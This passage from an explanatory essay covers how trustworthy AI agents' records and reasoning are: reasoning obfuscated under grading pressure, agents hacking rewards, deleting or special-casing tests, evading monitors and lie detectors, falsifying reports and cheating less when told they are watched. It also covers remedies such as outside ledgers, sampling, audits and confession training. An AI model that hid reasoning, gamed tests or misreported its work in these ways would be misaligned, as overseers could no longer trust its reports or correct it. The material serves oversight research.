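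Redwood also proposes changing only the reasoning in a sample of runs and checking whether the score changes. This is essentially the method of *Gaming the Judge*, applied to the developer's own reward code. The check can run automatically on many more episodes than anyone could read.

### Pressure that no grader applies directly

Hiding the reasoning from the grader doesn't fully protect it. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes models that were trained on toy tasks and penalised for mentioning in the final output that they had cheated. The models stopped mentioning it in their reasoning too, although no penalty applied there. A plausible explanation is that the same model writes both texts, so a habit it learns in one carries over to the other.

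Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that this kind of spillover matters more than Anthropic's accidents. He thinks Claude models put less of their thinking into the reasoning text than OpenAI's models do, partly because they don't distinguish strongly between reasoning and output. No experiment has separated the two causes.

Habits can also pass from one model to the next, because developers often train new models on text written by older ones. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview learned early in training from transcripts of earlier models, and that this chain goes back to models that did have some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A company that stopped all grading of reasoning today could therefore still produce models that leave some harmful content out of theirs.

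Other training settings may affect whether a model's reasoning matches its actions. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, saw two models learn to hack their rewards. One trained with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model's way of writing, and its reasoning did not match what it did. The other trained without that penalty and reasoned openly about the hacks. There were only two runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

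### How much pressure the reasoning can withstand

Google's run shows that enough pressure makes reasoning less informative, but nobody knows how much is enough. OpenAI's evidence suggests that a small amount may have little effect.

Redwood's review gives a rough measure of how much a model's written reasoning affected its scores in training. The measure is the amount of training multiplied by the share of runs in which the grader saw the reasoning and by how much the reasoning affected the score. Redwood guesses that GPT-5.4 Thinking's training might have involved ten trillion tokens. If graders saw the reasoning in 1.5% of that and it changed their verdict 1% of the time, the reasoning decided the score on 1.5 billion tokens.

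The 1% is an upper estimate of what OpenAI could have overlooked. Graders that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two graders without the reasoning agreed with each other when given slightly different instructions. If the two graders without the reasoning disagreed 3% of the time, for example, an additional 1% of disagreement would be hard to detect. Redwood thinks it's plausible that even this small fraction of OpenAI's training exceeds the total training in almost all the published research on how quickly reasoning becomes uninformative. Only OpenAI can check this, because the actual amount of training is a commercial secret.

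The calculation also assumes that weak pressure over many runs has as much effect as strong pressure over a few. Redwood knows of no strong evidence against this, but if training noise overwhelms weak pressure, the figure of 1.5 billion tokens overstates the danger.

OpenAI ran experiments on how much training it takes to change reasoning. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models, and on the whole the properties OpenAI studied, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, did not change substantially. Redwood found this convincing for those properties. Rare admissions might disappear at a different rate, and their absence is much harder to notice. If a model makes some admission in one run out of a thousand, a developer has to read about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

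Models are bad at controlling their reasoning on request, which is some reassurance. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study that gave more than 13 models instructions such as answering a genetics question without writing "chromosome" in the reasoning. Most managed this less than 10% of the time, and GPT-5.2 noticed that it had used a forbidden word, then used it four more times. However, Cheng points out that Gemini models are better at it, and that nobody knew this about Gemini 3.1 Pro at release because the test did not yet exist.

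What Google observed could happen even if models control their reasoning poorly when asked to, because training can make an agent less likely to write a word without the agent deliberately suppressing it. Task difficulty probably offers more protection. According to thezvi, Gemini 4 Argon can often evade a monitor that reads its reasoning when it has a motive to, but does worse on hard tasks as a result. Reasoning should therefore be most trustworthy about steps the model needs to write down, and least trustworthy about whether the work went well.

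A different approach is to apply pressure in the opposite direction. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) proposes rewarding reasoning that helps a reader predict the output. It relies on this identity:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

X is the task, Z the reasoning, O the output, and Y the property of the output that a monitor checks, such as whether the output cheats. The left side is the information that the reasoning gives about the whole output. A trainer can estimate it without labelled examples of cheating. It equals the information that the reasoning gives about Y plus any further information it gives about the output.

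Increasing the total information in an agent's reasoning doesn't guarantee more information about cheating. The reasoning could gain ten bits about how the code is laid out and lose the one bit that reveals the cheat. The paper assumes that training never removes information, in which case a monitor can't end up worse off. That assumption is hardest to defend when another part of the reward favours hiding the cheat, which is when a developer would most need the method to work.

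Measuring how much pressure is tolerable would take a series of training runs that differ only in how often the grader sees the reasoning and how much the reasoning affects the score. Researchers would also need an independent way to tell when the model had cheated, so they could count how many cheats it still disclosed. Redwood has asked OpenAI to repeat its experiments and measure rare admissions of bad intent. Until someone makes these measurements, a developer who finds that a grader saw 1% of the reasoning can't tell from that percentage whether there is anything the model has stopped disclosing.

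## Keeping a record that still shows the work

Moving the surgical sign-out to a quieter moment helped teams take part in it, and tying a search bonus to the quality of the answer stopped rewarding agents for empty searches in failed runs. Neither change lets a reader check whether a particular entry is true. To check that, the reader needs evidence from someone other than the worker, and it helps if the worker has little to gain from a false entry. Several remedies either provide that evidence or reduce that gain, and the resources they require vary widely.

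### A second log outside the harness

The harness log is the hardest part of a trace for an agent to fake, but it can be incomplete if the harness doesn't save everything. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone who wasn't there can check such a log, and found a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends three in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Both are also missing from the record when the harness rejects a call because it includes an argument the harness doesn't accept. With GPT-5.5 as the model, this happened in 19 of 28 runs, leaving records in which every line was true and nothing indicated a gap.

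Across five harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered records (9%) would have misled a reader. Nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent, so 9% isn't a typical rate for agent logs.

Some developers protect a log with a hash chain, which gives each entry a code calculated from that entry and the code before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. To test this protection, researchers added a hash chain to a coding harness called aider and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The chain passed verification all 28 times, because verification only detects changes made after an entry is recorded. None of the sixteen agent frameworks the researchers inspected keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

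Careful reading doesn't reliably catch altered records either. In one study, researchers changed one item in each of 115 records, for example by turning a failed test into a passed one. One AI reader caught 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the untouched originals. Another caught 85%, but only because it flagged records so readily that it also flagged 42% of the originals. Human annotators, voting in threes, caught 37%.

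The remedy in *Hearsay* is a second log, called a ledger, written by a separate process. One part sits between the harness and the model and copies every message. The other lists every program that starts and every file that changes. A short program then compares the ledger with the record. Anything missing from the record is an omission, and anything found only in the record is an invention or a rewrite. On the runs with GPT-5.5, with every rule fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. Apart from real gaps in SWE-agent's records, it flagged nothing in the 84 unaltered records.

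The researchers got that clean result after adjusting the program on an earlier set of records. It first flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records in that set, mostly because a run's last tool output never goes back to the model and so never reaches that part of the ledger. After the researchers wrote more exceptions, it flagged one. The ledger took up 2.8 times as much storage as the records it checked, and every log format needs its own short set of rules.

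A harness could get a false test result into the ledger by showing it to the model, because the ledger would copy it as a genuine message. When Dai, Yang and colleagues tried this, the ledger's list of programs still exposed the false result in all 11 runs that contained one, because the test program had ended with an error code. The company running the agent could also rewrite the ledger. Checking for that requires the model provider's own copies of the messages, which in this case matched the ledger for all 708 calls. Even a perfect ledger can show only that the model wrote "the fix is verified", not that the fix works.

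Hospital cameras already provide similar evidence, such as the footage that contradicted the notes on Najib Naagi. But cameras reduce the privacy of patients and staff, a problem an agent's developer rarely has to consider.

### What a reader can tell from the trace alone

Someone still has to interpret a complete log. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) showed a language model 40 agent runs and asked whether the agent had hacked its reward in each. The model saw the task, the trace and the final outcome, but none of the evaluation system's records, such as which files the grader used or where the score came from. It judged each run three times and was right 36.4% of the time, which is worse than chance. When the majority of the three judgments decided each run, it missed 65% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. With so few runs, its true accuracy could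 be close to 50%, but it is very unlikely to be high.

BenchShield's verdicts were 96% correct when it had evidence from the evaluation system. That isn't a fair comparison, because this test used a different set of 144 runs and BenchShield gave no verdict on 18 of them. Counting those 18 as failures lowers the figure to 84%. Some of the honest runs also only executed the task's reference solution, so they should have been easy to clear.

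The extra evidence still plausibly helped a great deal. In one task, an agent had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. One run did the matching, while another downloaded the hidden answers from a public repository and reformatted them. Both earned full marks. A reader of the second trace sees a download and has to know that those files were off limits. In another task, an agent tried to edit files left over from an earlier build and gave up. The attempt looks damning in the trace, even though the edit never reached the grader.

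Traces look more useful on a second benchmark, HackBench, which is part of *Aligning Autoresearch* by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026). It contains 169 runs by agents doing machine-learning research, and an AI reader has to identify the hacking commands in each run. The median run has 264 commands, one of which is a hack. The best reader, Claude Opus 5, found on average 73% of the hacking commands in a run, and 70% of the commands it named were hacks.

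In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) got even better results, with an AI judge catching every case of cheating. He gave coding agents tasks in which one visible test requires a wrong answer, so an agent can pass only by cheating.

| Test | What the reader had to decide | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchShield, trace only | Did the agent hack? | 40, hacked and honest | 36.4% correct |
| HackBench | Which commands were the hack? | 169, all hacked | F1 score of 64.9 out of 100 for the best model |
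| Truthgate | Did the agent cheat? | 55 cheats, 202 honest passes | All 55 caught, 5 honest passes flagged |

The F1 score combines the share of hacks found with the share of accusations that were correct, so it can't be compared directly with a percentage of correct verdicts. A likely reason for the difference between the first two rows is that HackBench has no honest runs, so it can't measure how often a reader would accuse an innocent agent, which BenchShield's reader did very often. The choice of model doesn't explain the difference, since BenchShield's evaluation also used Claude Opus 5.

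The hacks also differ in how easy they are to see in the trace. In 128 of HackBench's runs, a language model inserted the hack into an existing trace, two other models checked that it counted as a hack, and people settled disagreements. This process would probably have removed any hack that nobody could recognise from the trace. BenchShield's labellers could use evidence from outside the trace, such as the grader's code, so their labels include hacks that a trace barely shows. Ghosh's agents nearly always cheated in the same obvious way, by writing a special case for the impossible test into a short function.

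Anyone planning to rely on an AI reader should therefore test it on their own agents' runs, including honest ones, and label those runs using more information than the reader will see. A result from someone else's benchmark could overstate or understate the reader's accuracy on those runs.

Reviewers still need judgement, even with more evidence. Simple rules applied to Ghosh's tamper-proof logs caught only 27 of the 55 cheats. But the logs preserved evidence that the final files had lost. In three runs, the agent changed the impossible test to make it pass, ran the tests, then put the original back. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent asked to write a program for marking mathematics answers. Its program looked up the expected verdict in the software that was testing it. No action in the log broke a rule, and someone had to read the program to find the trick.

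BenchShield's full analysis cost $5 to $10 per run. Running the grader in a separate environment is cheaper. The researchers estimate that this would have closed most of the openings that let agents see hidden answers or tamper with the grading, but none of those that came from a weak definition of success.

### Watching a sample of the work

Nobody has to check every entry to learn how far to trust a log. Suppose a maintenance company does 1,000 jobs in a month and its log shows a safety check on all of them. Observers attend 60 jobs, chosen at random, and see a real check on 20. The best estimate for the whole month is 33%. The usual formula for the margin of error is

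1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is one third and n is 60, so the margin of error is about 12 points and the true figure is probably between 21% and 45%. By watching 6% of the work, the company has learned that its log is badly wrong.

The margin depends mostly on the number of jobs observed, so observing 60 would give almost as small a margin for 100,000 jobs. Cutting the margin to 6 points would take about 190 observations. If the company compared ten teams using only six observations of each, every team's margin would be nearly 40 points, and a ranking would mostly reflect luck. The company also can't tell from the sample which of the other 940 entries are true.

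Choosing observation times at random matters because an observer who comes only on weekday mornings, when observers work, won't see how the work is done at other times.

The estimate is also wrong if people work differently when watched. Most would be more careful, so the company should probably treat 33% as optimistic. Ghosh measured a related effect in AI agents by having Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempt the same 60 impossible tasks several times, with one sentence added to its instructions each time.

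| Added sentence | Tasks on which it cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests | 1 |

Success on ordinary tasks hardly changed. The last sentence worked best even though it doesn't mention an observer, so the risk of getting caught can't be the whole explanation. Sonnet may have treated all four sentences as reminders of what the user wanted.

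Ghosh then tested whether the agent would move its cheating to a tool it was told was unmonitored. He told the agent that its session was recorded, but gave it a second command tool, falsely described as unrecorded and unreviewed. The agent cheated on 4 of 60 tasks, compared with 6 when it had only the recorded tool, and never used the "private" tool to write a cheat. This is reassuring, but the experiment could easily have missed a small shift. It also covers only one model and one kind of cheat, and Ghosh wrote the logging software the study relies on.

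These results suggest that a developer can keep a sample of runs representative by recording every run, giving every agent the same notice, and choosing afterwards which runs to inspect. The agent then can't behave well only on the runs that will be inspected. An employer could do the same with video, but workers may reasonably object to constant recording.

### Audits with penalties

A sample measures how many entries are false. An audit with a penalty is supposed to make false entries rarer, and simple arithmetic gives a first idea of how many audits that takes. Faking an entry pays when

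saving > chance of an audit × chance that the audit detects the fake × penalty

Suppose skipping a check saves a worker 10 units of effort, an audit detects 80% of fakes, and the penalty for a detected fake is equivalent to 200 units. If the company audits 5% of entries, the expected penalty is 0.05 × 0.8 × 200 = 8 units, so the worker still gains by faking. The expected penalty exceeds the effort saved once the audit rate rises above 6.25%; at 7%, for example, it is 11.2 units.

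A bigger penalty allows fewer audits. With a penalty of 2,000, auditing fewer than one entry in a hundred would be enough in theory. But auditors make mistakes, and a mistaken penalty of 2,000 could ruin an honest worker. Mistakes also weaken deterrence. If auditors wrongly penalise one in ten of the honest entries they examine, an honest worker facing the 7% audit rate has an expected penalty of 1.4. Being honest then reduces the expected penalty from 11.2 to 1.4, and that reduction of 9.8 is less than the 10 saved by faking.

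The arithmetic also holds only if the worker could have done the check. An army commander whose required training takes more time than there is in a year can't comply, however often audits happen.

Within these limits, the reasoning applies fairly well to people. A nurse who hears that her hospital will check 7% of entries against camera footage can stop inventing observations that same day, as long as she believes the figure and cares about the penalty.

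A model in training responds to scores it has already received. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained small language models using a lie detector that checked a model's internal activity for signs of deception. They valued a truthful answer at 1, an undetected lie at 2 and a detected lie at −1. If the detector catches a lie with probability p, the lie is worth 2 − 3p on average. Deterrence should therefore work once p exceeds one third, because a lie is then worth less on average than a truthful answer.

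The result was different with GRPO, which learns from a model's own attempts. When the detector caught less than about 70 to 75% of lies, the models lied in more than 85% of their answers. This is probably because p changed during training. The researchers had measured the detector on ordinary lies, but training rewarded the lies that got past it. In one extreme setting, every answer began with a remark about responding with caution, followed by "Initial reports suggest" and something untrue.

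A nurse can also learn what auditors overlook, but she may see a handful of audits a year, while a model in training gets feedback on thousands of attempts. For the same reason, a checker's average error rate can be a poor guide to its safety. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites research in which systematic false positives, where a checker keeps approving the same kind of wrong answer, ruined training in ways that overall rates didn't predict.

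Penalising lies worked when detection was very good. The trained model lied in 8% of its answers when the detector caught 95% of lies, and in 93% when it caught 57%. With a method that trains only on a fixed set of paired answers, the lying rate stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates, probably because the training gave the model no feedback on which of its own lies had succeeded. Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch over 90% of lies and a separate monitor that isn't used in training.

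### Records kept only for learning

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington Dulles airport descended too early and narrowly missed a ridge. The airline warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew, who had not heard the warning, made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme for reporting safety incidents in 1975, but pilots had reason to be wary of confessing to an agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976, NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has collected the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Its staff remove identifying details before adding a report to the database, and return a dated slip to the pilot as proof of filing. The FAA has agreed not to use the reports for enforcement, except for accidents and crimes. If it learns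 of a violation some other way, a pilot who filed a report within ten days can usually avoid a suspension or fine, as long as the violation wasn't deliberate.

ASRS therefore changes the consequences of a candid report for its writer, but the regulator gives up some evidence it could have used for discipline. Pilots also choose what to report, so the number of reports doesn't measure how often a problem occurs. A sudden rise might come from more near misses or from a safety campaign that encouraged people to report.

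A hospital could collect accounts of missed checks in the same way, through a unit that never gives names to ward managers. Staff would then be more likely to report that the surgeon was absent or that the night shift was two nurses short. The hospital would still need another way to deal with staff who invent observations, because confidential reporting relies on people wanting to help.

The equivalent for AI agents is to keep some logs out of training. A developer might set aside a random tenth of training runs, have a monitor read them and never turn its findings into a reward. If the monitor finds that agents are deleting tests, the developer can make the tests impossible to delete instead of penalising whatever the monitor flagged. Fixing the cause is slower than adding a penalty, and finding it may take several attempts. The separation can also fail by accident, as it did at OpenAI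 and Anthropic when written reasoning reached their graders.

Even with a tenth of the runs left ungraded, the monitor has to examine something the training grader doesn't reward, such as the outside ledger or the results of hidden tests. If the grader rewards diligent-looking logs in the other nine tenths, the model will learn to write them in every run, including the ungraded ones.

### Rewarding an honest account separately

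Sometimes a developer can get an honest account by asking for one. In Ghosh's experiments, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 cheated 52 times and never mentioned it while they worked, but they disclosed every cheat when he asked for a final report that included anything the user should know. But in *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which examined final reports from agents that had broken a rule, Gemma 4 26B falsely reported that it had complied in 12 of 20 runs, while Qwen 3.8 27B never did so in 10.

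OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to be honest about their own behaviour. After the model answers, it must produce a second output, called a confession, that lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and that score has no effect on the reward for the answer. A model that has fooled the main grader therefore keeps its reward and can get more by admitting in the confession that it did so.

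A model could presumably fool the confession grader as well, but *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that it usually has less reason to try. Suppose a coding problem is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. The trick then has the higher expected reward. Suppose also that denying the trick would fool the confession grader half the time. Admitting it is easy, because the model can point to the line of code and the grader can check it. If an admission convinces the confession grader more than half the time, admitting the trick has a higher expected reward than denying it.

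An experiment with a deliberately weak grader supports this argument. The model had to write texts with a set number of words in each sentence, and the grader was bad at counting words. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have twelve words, and the grader became less accurate at spotting failures. The same grader scored the confessions, but they became more accurate, until they reported nearly all of the model's failures. Some of this improvement might have happened without the extra reward, since learning a trick may also make a model better at recognising it.

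OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke instructions without confessing 4.4% of the time. As worded, this is a share of all answers, so if the model had broken instructions in 20% of them, it would have left more than a fifth of its violations unconfessed. OpenAI attributes most of the missed confessions to confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't know it had made a mistake. Confessions are therefore least useful when an agent mistakenly believes it has read every file.

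Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. After training, a model that had misbehaved was much more likely to admit outright that it had failed to follow an instruction. The result seemed to go the other way in one test, where the model had a reason to do badly on purpose because a high score would stop the company from releasing it. After training, it often admitted to giving wrong answers but left out the reason, so a reader could still take them for ordinary mistakes.

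A monitor also received the model's confession, its written reasoning, or both. In the many tests that measured whether a hint had influenced the answer, the confession was often less helpful than the reasoning. Reasoning can reveal problems that nobody thought to include in the confession's questions. Confessions still worked when the model answered without written reasoning.

Other researchers have trained models to report honestly in different ways. Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models without rewards, on examples in which they make factual mistakes and then admit them when asked. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), this training also made models more willing to admit hidden goals. That paper's own method puts the honest reporter in a small set of extra parameters, which the developer switches off while the model does its main task. Training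 the reporter therefore can't change the main answers, whereas confession training adjusts the same parameters that produce them.

All of these methods depend on what developers do with the reports. OpenAI's rule that a confession can't lower the reward for the answer serves the same purpose as the FAA's agreement with pilots. If a developer uses confessions to find hacked runs and then penalises those runs, later models will have a reason to confess less. But if the developer never acts on confessions, collecting them is wasted effort. Fixing the task that made cheating possible is a reasonable compromise, though it still takes away what the model was gaining by cheating.

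### When the new check becomes a target

These checks work partly because little depends on them yet. If a developer starts rewarding agents when their records match the outside ledger, an agent gains nothing by inventing a test run, but it can still run an irrelevant test and produce a genuine entry in both its own record and the ledger. If a ward's budget depends on what observers see, staff will learn when the observers come. A hospital that rewards departments for the number of confidential reports will receive many about trivial problems, such as broken printers.

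Some evidence suggests that training can make an agent's honesty more dependent on what it thinks the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested models with opposite beliefs about their grader. Some believed that it rewarded finishing the task while the company's leaders wanted honesty, and others believed the reverse. The models then faced bad consequences unless they falsified regulatory reports. Their beliefs made only a small difference to how often they fabricated early in reinforcement learning, but a much larger difference late in training. A model like this could stop writing accurate logs once it thinks accuracy no longer earns points.

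A check can be more or less of a target, as Campbell's version of the law implies. A developer who uses a hidden check once, to choose among eight finished models, might pick one that happens to be good at hiding its shortcuts. A developer who trains on the same check gives the model thousands of chances to learn how to hide them. It therefore makes sense to save the most informative checks for rare decisions, and to keep at least one that affects no reward or choice of model. If its results start to differ from those of the check in use, the developer will want to act on them, and will then need another unused check to compare against.
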